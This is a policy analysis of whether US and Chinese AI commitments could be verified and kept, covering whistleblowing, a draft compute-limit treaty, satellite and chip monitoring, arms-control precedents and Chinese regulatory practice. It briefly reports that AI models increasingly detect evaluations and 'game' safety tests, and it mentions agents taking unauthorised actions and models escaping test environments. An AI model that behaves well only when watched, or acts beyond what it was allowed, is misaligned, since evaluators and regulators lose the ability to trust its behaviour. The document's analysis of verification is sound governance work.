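One person can sometimes expose what a government is hiding. In 2003 Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon in Beijing, wrote to Chinese-language broadcasters that the city's hospitals had far more SARS patients than officials admitted. The broadcasters did not publish his letter, but *Time* magazine did, and within weeks the health minister and Beijing's mayor lost their posts. Jiang succeeded because he reached a publication that Chinese censors did not control. But in January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new infection.

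Someone at a Chinese AI laboratory who wanted to report a broken promise would face similar obstacles. Law professors lost their social media accounts for criticising the network identity scheme, which was public. An employee who revealed a secret model would take a greater risk, particularly since China widened its Anti-Espionage Law in 2023 to cover documents and data that bear on national security. Lawsuits make company documents public in some countries, but Chinese courts work under Party leadership and are unlikely to expose something the state wants hidden. Public comments on draft rules might at least show foreign inspectors whom to interview, but the CAC does not publish them.

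Information still leaks out of closed states. In August 2002, for example, an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, although Western intelligence agencies may already have known about it.

China also runs official channels for informants. The generative AI measures give users a right to complain to the authorities. According to MLex's *Chinese regulator launches reporting portal for AI-linked violations* (2026), the CAC's new reporting channel takes complaints about 14 types of violation, including unsafe training data for large language models. In 2019 the State Council told regulators to reward and protect insiders who report serious violations, using the Chinese word for "whistleblower". These channels could help Beijing catch a company that is cheating, but the complaints all go to the government, which decides whether anyone else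 hears about them. If the government had ordered the violation, the informant would be reporting it to the people responsible.

The rules on reporting incidents have the same limit. The CAC's measures, in force since 1 November 2025, bind all network operators in China, including foreign ones, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents* says that operators of critical infrastructure must report an incident within one hour and most others within four. Operators must report only incidents above a threshold, such as a leak of a million people's personal data or direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000). Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime* adds that operators must send a full report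 within 72 hours, and that the measures may not cover incidents outside China.

These thresholds measure damage to networks, data and money, so a company might not have to report that its model deceived testers or briefly escaped a test environment without harming anything. Foreign governments also have no right to see the reports. But the measures show that Beijing can set a definition, a threshold and a deadline when it wants to, and the incident channel with the United States still has none of these.

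Employees of American AI companies have more freedom to speak, but their legal protection has gaps. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. Weeks later, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws were insufficient because they focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives special protection mainly to employees whose job is to manage the most serious safety risks. Democracies can also severely punish disclosures about national security, as Israel did when it imprisoned Mordechai Vanunu for 18 years after he told a British newspaper about its nuclear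 weapons programme.

The American and Chinese systems differ less in law than in practice. An American engineer who speaks out may lose a job or a great deal of money, but newspapers can print what the engineer says, and officials in Beijing can read it.

### The terms of a draft agreement

Outsiders who cannot count on informants need other ways to check compliance. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty with concrete terms in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that considers human extinction a likely result of superintelligence, and they acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

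The United States and China would lead the agreement. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which is less than developers used for some leading models of 2025. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Owners would have to keep in a declared facility any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each state would have 120 days to submit a register of these clusters with their locations and, where available, serial numbers. It would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

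The limit of 16 chips comes from a calculation. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second. If 16 of them run at half their capacity, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so the lower threshold would take

10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) = 625,000 seconds

or about a week. The upper threshold is 100 times higher and would take about two years. The owner of a small undeclared cluster could therefore reach the monitored range fairly easily but would struggle to reach the banned one.

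The text also tries to create societal verification by treaty. States would have to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, treat confidentiality agreements as void where they block reports of violations, and accept that punishing an informant is itself a violation. China would have to let its citizens take state secrets to a body that Americans help to run, which it might find harder to accept than the limits on chips.

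A state would have to open a suspected site to a surprise inspection within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only after the agreement's Executive Council approved the inspection by consensus. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states no right to refuse a surprise inspection, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that no state has ever asked for one.

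### How small a data centre can hide

Satellites can observe a state without its permission. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well satellite imagery and other methods could find undeclared data centres of different sizes. The last column of the table extends the draft agreement's assumptions about chip speed to larger clusters.

| Computing power, in H100 chips | Power use | What is visible from outside | Time to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations |
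|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building | About 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | About 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | About 4 months |

Satellites can find most of the largest facilities if nobody is trying to hide them, but smaller ones are much harder to detect. The evidence is thin because it comes mainly from one image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

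The draft agreement would apply to clusters of more than 16 chips, but satellites become unreliable at detecting clusters smaller than about 10,000 chips. Outsiders would need sales records, electricity bills, police searches and people willing to talk to find clusters between these sizes. The inspected state controls most of these sources, so the lack of societal verification matters most for clusters in this range.

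Bans on research would be even harder to check. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A state could hide that much equipment almost anywhere, so he puts whistleblowers first among ways to find secret projects. Whistleblowers may also become less useful as AI systems do more of the research, because fewer people will know what a laboratory is working on.

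### What is technically ready

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. Three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. These need relatively little preparation, but how well they would work is unclear because it depends on how loyal the people hiding a violation are and how well they lie. The other three use security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like electricity use. Cheats could probably get around these until researchers make substantial progress.

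The tools for checking compliance that are ready now work best where people can speak freely. Those that would suit a closed society are unfinished, and Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop chip features strong enough to resist a state that cheats in secret.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, although it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) supplements its inspectors with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals on nuclear equipment, and data centres could use similar devices.

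Governments can also count chips as factories make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think this makes it feasible to track new chips from the factory to a declared data centre. Existing chips would be harder to account for, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China is building its own supply chain.

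*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes two ways to check where exported chips have gone. The first, inspection by video link, is already fairly established. The second is new and measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. This could show that a chip is not in a forbidden country, but not what its owner is doing with it.

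### Transparency against security

Governments may refuse checks even when they intend to keep a promise. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explained why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's weapons to show compliance, but not so much that a rival could use it to attack or outmatch that state.

Suppose *d* is the least transparency that would let a rival detect cheating, and *s* is the most that a state can allow without endangering itself. They can reach an agreement only if

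*d* ≤ *s*

Coe and Vaynman argue that this condition is often not met, using the cases of Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, great-power rivalry between the world wars, and the Cold War.

In AI, *d* is high because one training run looks much like another from outside. To find out what a data centre is doing, an inspector may have to examine code and data that are also trade or military secrets. A register of chips would reveal where they are, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that concentrating chips in declared places would make it easier for other states to disable them. Chinese and American generals could both reasonably read the register as a list of targets. The draft agreement would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, which would reduce the danger to the inspected state but make cheating there easier.

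Better technology could lower *d*. Baker and colleagues hope to build devices that confirm a declared computation without revealing the model or its data. If these worked, a secretive state could prove more while disclosing less, which might allow an agreement that is impossible today.

### Three precedents

Soviet leaders rejected on-site inspection as legalised spying for decades, but accepted it under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American inspectors spent years outside the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They could weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but could not enter the factory. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, *d* was low because missiles are large and easy to count. Mikhail Gorbachev was also unusually willing to open his country, so other one-party states might refuse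 similar inspections.

The inspections ended in 2001, so the United States had to rely on its own intelligence when it accused Russia of a violation in 2014, and Russia denied the charge for years.

China already lets foreign inspectors into some of its civil nuclear sites. Its agreement with the IAEA took effect in 1989, and in 2002 it became the first of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to bring into force an additional protocol, which gives the agency more information. This shows that Chinese ministries can work with international inspectors for decades. But China chooses which civilian sites to offer, the agency inspects only a few of them, and military sites are excluded. The inspections do not check whether China is limiting its arsenal. Military sites would be harder to leave out of an AI agreement, because the military and companies can train models on the same chips. China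 also chose to stop its annual reports to the agency on civil plutonium stocks after giving the figures for 2016.

The third precedent involved no inspectors. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, China had to end production of the gas CFC-11 by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that global emissions had been rising since about 2012. Stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma sample air that blows over from China. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used the stations' measurements to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, mostly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Chinese officials disputed that illegal use was widespread but tightened enforcement. By 2019, emissions from the region had fallen to about their level before the rise.

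People inside China also helped. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam manufacturers, and 18 companies in ten provinces confirmed that they used the gas. They seem to have spoken openly because many in the trade treated its use as normal. Staff at a secret AI laboratory would be much more careful.

The CFC-11 case is encouraging because outsiders detected the violation from abroad and it then largely stopped. But the gas left a chemical trace that no government could stop at its border. A data centre is harder to identify because many other buildings also give off heat and draw electricity. The CFC-11 violators also seem to have been private manufacturers, some perhaps hidden by local officials. Beijing had little reason to defend them, but it would have more reason to protect a laboratory working on its orders.

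### China's AI safety association

Technical bodies can build some confidence by comparing tests, even where inspectors are not allowed in. China's representative in these exchanges is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in Paris in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a network of existing institutions centred on Tsinghua University in Beijing, whose leaders have credibly claimed government support. Its prominent figures include the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying.

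The association calls itself China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, but Singer and colleagues found that it does not test models itself. Some of its members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). They test for a range of risks, from whether a model damages China's image to whether it would help make dangerous chemicals, but the quality of their tests is sometimes unclear. Party leaders called for an AI safety supervision system in 2024, but according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the association is more a platform for engagement abroad than such a system.

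It was still mainly a forum in July 2026, when it held a closed-door meeting in Shanghai on evaluation and standards. According to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), more than 70 people attended, including delegates from the United States and Britain. Yao presented his team's work on automated testing and named misuse, loss of control and "cognitive erosion" as the main risks.

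Testing in China is growing outside the association. CAICT invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July 2026 and promised to publish the results (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities were building a benchmark for problems such as data leaks and false answers. These problems matter to users, but foreign governments worry more about others. At the Shanghai conference where the association met, visitors from the Asia Society heard that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance duty and that regulators concentrate on information security and content (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). Several people there also argued that American chip controls leave Chinese laboratories with less computing power for safety tests.

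Foreign governments can test Chinese models without anyone's permission once they are released, but this cannot reveal models that developers have kept back. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, has evaluated the security and safeguards of GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost never noticing a test to nearly matching American ones within a few months. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could mislead an honest laboratory as easily as a foreign inspector.

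### What Chinese scholars propose

Some Chinese experts want checks that do not depend on trust. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) argues that countries should not wait to rebuild trust before cooperating, as they are usually advised to, because Cold War arms control relied on seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections while the two sides remained enemies. Dong, who works at a Tsinghua research centre that co-hosted the association's July meeting, proposes testing models for dangerous abilities before release. After release, tamper-evident records would show which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Third parties could repeat the tests, and cryptography would let a company prove that something had happened without revealing its model or data.

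Dong also complains that American companies and institutions write the standards and then judge their own products by them. The complaint has some force, but Dong's first example is a report by Britain's AI Security Institute on 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on American models. The institute published findings about another country's companies, and Chinese testers are not yet known for doing the same.

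Another proposal, in a report that AI Safety in China summarises, would give the United Nations the central role. According to the report, only a few countries take part in cross-border tests of advanced models. The proposal includes shared testing tools, early warnings between countries and emergency procedures for catastrophic risks.

Dong's plan would appeal to a government that does not want its citizens talking to foreign inspectors, because machines would produce the evidence. The article gives no role to whistleblowers or journalists. But a tamper-evident record covers only the computers fitted with the recording system, so finding the others would still require an informant, a satellite or a search.

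## Whether commitments last at home

A government can sign a commitment sincerely, let inspectors in, and still fail to keep it because the people who must carry it out want something else. Domestic durability is how well a commitment survives changes in leaders' priorities, disputes between agencies, weak local enforcement and pressure from firms. A state may also stop needing the agreement, for example if it learns to make the chips it used to import. Most of the evidence on these pressures comes from China, though research on changes of leader covers many countries.

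### New leaders and new priorities

*Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel 2009) examines military alliances between pairs of states from 1919 to 2001. Non-democratic states were more likely to abandon an alliance before its scheduled end when a new leader relied on different social groups for support than the previous leader had. Such changes made no difference in democracies.

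QoG's *Number of SOLS changes in the year*, an entry in a political science database, counts changes in the groups whose support keeps a leader in power, rather than all changes of leader. If one Chinese leader handed over to another who depended on the same Party elite, the researchers might not record a change. Their finding is therefore a stronger warning about a coup or regime collapse than about an orderly succession in Beijing.

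Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, extended the work to United Nations votes, economic sanctions and trade. As with alliances, democracies were steadier in their UN votes and sanctions. In an interview about the book, *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, Mattes (2023) gives two reasons. An elected leader needs so many supporters that some probably supported the previous leader too, whereas a military ruler may need only a small group and can be replaced by someone with a completely different one. Legislatures, courts and officials can also obstruct a leader who wants to change course. South African judges, for example, ruled that the government could not leave the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval.

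Democracies still reverse their commitments. Besides the Iran agreement and the Paris accord, Donald Trump's first administration left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over military sites, and began to leave the World Health Organization. Joe Biden stopped the WHO withdrawal, and Trump restarted it on the first day of his second term. Mattes warned in 2023 that polarisation could end the stability found in the historical data, because new leaders might undo their predecessors' work just for the sake of undoing it.

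Trade was the exception, since new leaders with different supporters changed trade policy in democracies as well as in non-democracies. Trade may also be the best guide to AI, because a limit on powerful models would create clear winners and losers at home, as a tariff does. Few voters, by contrast, notice how their country votes at the United Nations. China and the United States also held their first AI dialogue of 2026 during trade talks. If AI commitments follow the same pattern as trade policy, American promises may be no more likely than Chinese ones to survive a change of leadership.

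This research provides little evidence about leaders who stay in office but change priorities. Xi Jinping defended China's "zero-Covid" controls for almost three years, then abandoned most of them within weeks in December 2022. He also oversaw a severe campaign against internet companies that began in late 2020, and later courted the same companies to revive the economy. The likelihood that Xi will stay in power is therefore not a good reason for a foreign government to trust a Chinese AI commitment, because he could abandon it while still in office.

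### The data-export rules

China's rules on sending data abroad changed between 2022 and 2024, even though Xi stayed in power. The CAC's strict measures took effect in September 2022, after a public comment period the year before. A company had to pass a government security assessment before exporting data if it held personal information on more than a million people, if it wanted to send "important data", or if it had sent personal information on 100,000 people abroad since the start of the previous year. For sensitive information, such as medical records, the threshold was 10,000 people.

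Companies that were already exporting data had until 1 March 2023 to comply. Each application went first to the local CAC office and then to the national one. The law firm Seyfarth reported that by 22 February the Beijing office had helped more than 310 organisations with possible applications and formally received 48. Two applicants, a hospital and Air China, had won approval.

The authorities gave way on the deadline first. According to Insurance Journal's *China Eases Deadline Pressure for Multinationals’ Compliance With Data Security Rules* (2023), lawyers said that the amount of disclosure and the repeated arguments over documents had made the deadline impossible for many companies to meet. In practice, companies now only had to apply by 1 March.

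Thousands of data export requests were still waiting for approval, according to China Economic Review's *China yet to approve around 75% of data export applications*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Brussee writes that the rules caused "mass paralysis" in the local offices that had to carry out the assessments. A year after the rules took effect, lawyers told the regulatory news service PaRR that most multinational companies that had received a decision had been banned from exporting at least some of their data (*China’s stringent data export assessments leave MNCs in limbo, say lawyers*).

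Agencies also had different priorities. In August 2023 the State Council, worried about falling foreign investment, called for easier data transfers for foreign companies. Six weeks later, on 28 September, the CAC published a draft that would exempt many routine data exports. *A First Look at the Provisions on Regulating and Promoting Cross-border Data* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents the draft as an answer to practical problems with the earlier rules. Bird & Bird's *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2023) gives a comment deadline of 15 October, so the public had 18 days to respond, eight of them a national holiday.

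The final version, issued in March 2024, was even looser. The draft had exempted companies that expected to export the personal information of fewer than 10,000 people in a year, and the final text raised the limit to 100,000, as long as none of the information was sensitive. Companies may have asked for the higher limit, but the State Council had already told the CAC to loosen the rules, so the comments may not have caused the change.

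| Applications | Number | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, to February 2023 | 48 submitted | 2 | 4% |
| Beijing, to January 2024 | 117 submitted, 45 accepted for review | 39 | 33% of those submitted, 87% of those accepted |
| All China, 2024 | Not stated | Not stated | Over 90% |
| All China, "important data" only, to March 2025 | 44 reviewed | 37 | 84% |

The January 2024 figures come from National Law Review, the 2024 rate from Chik, in *China approved more than 90 per cent of overseas data transfers*, and the last row from Morrison Foerster's *China's New CBDT Regime*. These figures overstate the reversal. The later rates seem to cover only applications the CAC had decided, and even before the rules changed, Beijing companies usually won approval once the CAC had accepted their papers. The main obstacle was getting the papers accepted, and the relief removed it for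 most companies by no longer requiring them to apply.

The state also continued to decide which data could leave the country, including the data that mattered most to it. The 44 applications involving important data covered 509 items, and the CAC allowed companies to export only 325 of them. Brussee sees the episode as one of the CAC's swings between prioritizing security and prioritizing development, in which officials learned that too much control could harm security in other ways.

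An AI commitment could fail in the same way if it required officials to review more models or data centres than they could handle. This is less likely if the rule covers only the largest training runs, since few Chinese companies can afford them. The draft superintelligence agreement by Scher and colleagues would cover every cluster of more than 16 advanced chips, so officials would have far more sites to review and a backlog would be more likely.

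### What local officials report

China's central government depends on local officials to enforce its rules, but they often have reasons not to. Their careers benefit from growth and investment, and a factory that shuts down to meet a pollution target provides neither. In the early years of China's 2013 clean air plan, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions, disabled monitors and delayed enforcement. Scientists later traced much of the illegal production or use of CFC-11 to the same two provinces.

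In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, the economists Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) measured how far this kind of behaviour distorted the figures. They compared readings just before and just after cities replaced older monitoring with automated stations. Cities switched on different days, which allowed 654 separate analyses. Reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to breathe in, rose by 35 per cent immediately after the switch and stayed higher.

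Reported pollution rose by a third when cities changed their monitoring equipment. The air could not have become that much dirtier each time, so the earlier figures must have been too low. Poor equipment may explain part of the gap, but Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air, where officials had more to lose from accurate figures. After the switch, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters, which suggests that the old figures had led them to underestimate the danger.

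Beijing responded to local evasion by sending inspection teams that reported directly to the central government. The first visited Hebei around the start of 2016, and by the end of 2017 teams had covered every mainland province. Automatic monitors alone did not end cheating. In 2016, environmental officials in the city of Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into monitors to lower the readings, and a court later jailed them.

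The case is a warning that local officials may protect an AI company or data centre that brings investment and prestige, especially in poorer provinces such as Guizhou, which has built much of its economic strategy around cloud computing. It is also somewhat encouraging, because the central government got much more accurate figures within a few years of deciding it wanted them. But this depended on Beijing wanting to know, and central inspectors would not help foreigners if the central government itself had decided to cheat.

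### A treaty plan and Chinese politics

Plans for AI treaties tend to treat each country as a single actor that either complies or does not. *A Narrow Path*, published in 2024 by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a 20-year ban on the most powerful AI systems. States would also ban AI systems that improve other AI systems and require licences for models above a certain size. Each country would have a regulator with "adequate independence" from politicians and the power to stop training runs, withdraw licences and dissolve companies.

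In 2025 a critic examined how the plan would work in China and identified four weaknesses.

| Weakness | How the plan could fail | How good is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators are not independent | Officials let companies under-report, a little more each time | Strong on dependence, weaker on what follows from it |
| Local governments shield firms | Officials manage inspections to protect a local champion | Strong, from air pollution |
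| Companies find loopholes | A company trains several models below the limit and combines them | Weak for this example, stronger for limits on computing power in general |
| The state stops needing the treaty | China makes its own advanced chips and has less to lose by leaving | Good, from research on alliances |

On independence, the critic cites failed efforts to regulate the power industry at arm's length in the early 2000s, and the share listing of the financial technology company Ant Group. In November 2020 regulators stopped the listing, which would have been the world's largest, two days before trading was due to start. The Ant case shows that Chinese regulators follow political leaders, but also that they can be very powerful when they do. A dependent regulator could enforce an AI commitment well while leaders cared about it, and stop as soon as they lost interest. The critic suggests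 aiming instead for competence and outside oversight, as in China's civil nuclear industry. That is more realistic than independence, although international inspections of that industry are limited.

To counter local protection, the critic proposes that an international body give local officials equipment and training, which would also let it observe them without accusing anyone. The critic also thinks more direct Party involvement might help, citing a study that linked it with greater openness in food-safety regulation. Inspectors sent from Beijing have a better record on pollution, but using either inspectors or the Party would make the commitment depend more heavily on the central leadership.

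The loophole argument is less convincing. In the critic's scenario, a laboratory trains several models that each fall below the licensing limit, then merges them into a far more capable one. Nobody has shown that merging would improve capability that much, and a treaty could close the loophole by counting the computing power of related models together. A more serious problem is that developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. The critic cites two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which approached the abilities of larger Western models with much less training. Any fixed limit would therefore allow more powerful models every year, in the United States as much as in China.

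The critic also mentions the shopping company Pinduoduo, whose app exploited flaws in the Android operating system to collect users' data. The case shows that one Chinese technology company had weak internal checks, but it is poor evidence that Chinese AI laboratories would evade a treaty more than their American rivals, who have the same commercial reasons to do so.

The critic expects the fourth weakness to be the hardest to fix. China has a reason to comply while it needs foreign chips and markets, but that reason weakens as it learns to do without them. Research on alliances supports this. In *Terminating Alliances*, Leeds and Savun found that states were more likely to break an alliance opportunistically after something had changed its value to a member, such as a shift in international power. The critic's examples include a democracy, the United States, which left the Anti-Ballistic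 Missile Treaty when it wanted missile defences. The critic also cites North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as it moved towards building a bomb, and Russia, which abandoned a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe.

Chip exports can therefore help hold an agreement together only if China is receiving chips it could lose. American restrictions on chip sales give China another reason to become self-sufficient. The critic would also offer rewards, such as access to advanced chips with built-in monitoring and a share of the profits from very powerful AI.

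The critic does not conclude that a treaty with China is impossible, and suggests that the United States and its leading AI companies may be the bigger obstacle.

### An experiment in Vietnam

The best evidence that consultation can make a rule last comes from Vietnam. For *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies*, Malesky and Taussig worked with the Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry, which has close ties to the government. While the labour ministry was drafting a rule to protect workers who handle dangerous chemicals, the researchers recruited 1,200 firms in 11 provinces around Hanoi and randomly divided them into three groups.

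| Group | Firms | What they received | Had heard of the draft a year later | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 388 | A video about the chamber's work | 20% | 36% |
| Information | 295 | The draft, a summary and a video on 11 of its clauses | 45% | 35% |
| Participation | 517 | The same, and an invitation to comment on each clause | 58% | 40% |

About 13 months later, the chamber offered each firm a free visit from a chemical safety expert, who would advise it and assess its compliance with the rule. The experts did not know which firms had been invited to comment. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as size and industry, the invited firms complied with 5.5 percentage points more of the rule than the control group, an improvement of about 15 per cent. They were also about 9 percentage points more likely to let the expert onto the factory floor.

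The firms' views of the government also improved. At the start, about half the firms agreed that officials understood businesses like theirs well enough to regulate them. Agreement rose by about 24 points among the invited firms and 17 points among the others.

The compliance figure depends on an assumption about the 38 per cent of the 830 second-round firms that would not let the expert see the factory. The researchers treated these firms as complying with none of the rule. This is probably too harsh, so they tested other assumptions. The effect remained statistically significant as long as these firms complied with no more than about 32 per cent of the rule on average, roughly half the rate among firms that allowed a visit. Under the least favourable assumption, the estimated effect was about −6 points and not statistically significant. The result on factory access doesn't depend on these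 assumptions, but the researchers had not named access as a test of compliance before the experiment.

Malesky and Taussig conclude that firms complied because being asked to comment made the government's authority seem more legitimate. Firms that received the draft without an invitation to comment did no better than the control group, so information alone does not explain the result. Influence over the draft does not explain it either, because only 28 per cent of the invited firms made comments detailed enough to be useful, and the estimated effect was larger when the researchers left those firms out.

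The revision loosened some requirements and tightened others. The draft banned welding within 20 metres of a chemical store, and the revised version reduced the distance to 15 metres. It also raised the minimum height of equipment above a worker's platform from 0.9 metres to 1 metre. Firms' comments contributed directly to only three changes.

It is unclear how far this applies to AI. The effect was strongest among small and medium-sized firms, which Vietnamese officials usually ignore, so an invitation may have meant a lot to them. Large Chinese AI companies already have access to the government and may not feel honoured by a CAC comment period. A government also can't consult every firm. In *How do firms feel about participation by their peers*, Malesky and Taussig (2019) ran an online experiment in which hearing that other firms had taken part improved firms' views of the state's regulatory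 authority, but not of the rule itself.

The CAC also does not publish replies to comments, or even the comments themselves, and this may matter. In the Vietnamese experiment, every invited firm later received a report on what the drafters had done, and firms that had made substantive comments got individual answers. In an earlier study of Vietnamese firms, *The Danger of Not Listening to Firms*, Malesky and Taussig (2017) found that taking part improved compliance only when firms thought the government was responsive. Firms that took part but felt ignored were less likely to comply than firms that had not taken part at all. If the same is true in China, a consultation that only looks open could reduce compliance with a rule.

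### When comments remove the part that matters

Chinese consultations on AI rules have mostly loosened them, but a looser rule may be no worse if firms obey it more. Suppose, as a simplification, that a rule's effect is its strictness multiplied by the rate at which firms comply. In Vietnam the invitation raised compliance from 36 to about 41.5 per cent, so the rule could have been about 13 per cent less strict and had the same effect (36 ÷ 41.5 = 0.87).

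This trade-off fails when comments lead regulators to exempt an activity completely, because there is nothing to comply with. The final text of China's generative AI measures exempts research and any use not offered to the public. A company can therefore train a powerful model and use it in its own research without the measures applying. A commitment on advanced AI would have to cover both training and internal use, since a model could escape its developers' control, or help build a more dangerous successor, before the company sold it to anyone.

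However, the 2023 rule does not prove that companies would defeat a real safety limit. The CAC wrote it mainly to control what the public sees, and private experiments do not threaten that aim. Officials may have readily exempted research because they had little interest in regulating it. Sun and Zeng also think the draft never covered purely internal research, in which case the comments clarified an existing exemption.

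Brussee found that CAC rules close to national security hardly change after consultation, so a limit on dangerous models might survive if leaders saw it as a security matter. But security can also be an argument for loosening rules, as it probably was in 2023, and companies could make that argument against any limit on training. The CAC also relaxed its data-export rules when they became too costly, even though they concerned national security.

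Democracies make similar exemptions. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, and generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. Companies everywhere have strong reasons to ask for such exemptions, and the people who would benefit from a stricter rule are harder to organise.

Commitments could last better if governments agreed on the details internationally before their ministries wrote domestic rules. If China and the United States agreed only on "guardrails" and left each ministry to define them, companies could narrow the commitment through their comments on the domestic rule, and nobody could say that either government had broken its word. If the international text named research and internal use, other governments could tell that a ministry had broken the promise by exempting them, simply by comparing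 the final rule with the agreement.
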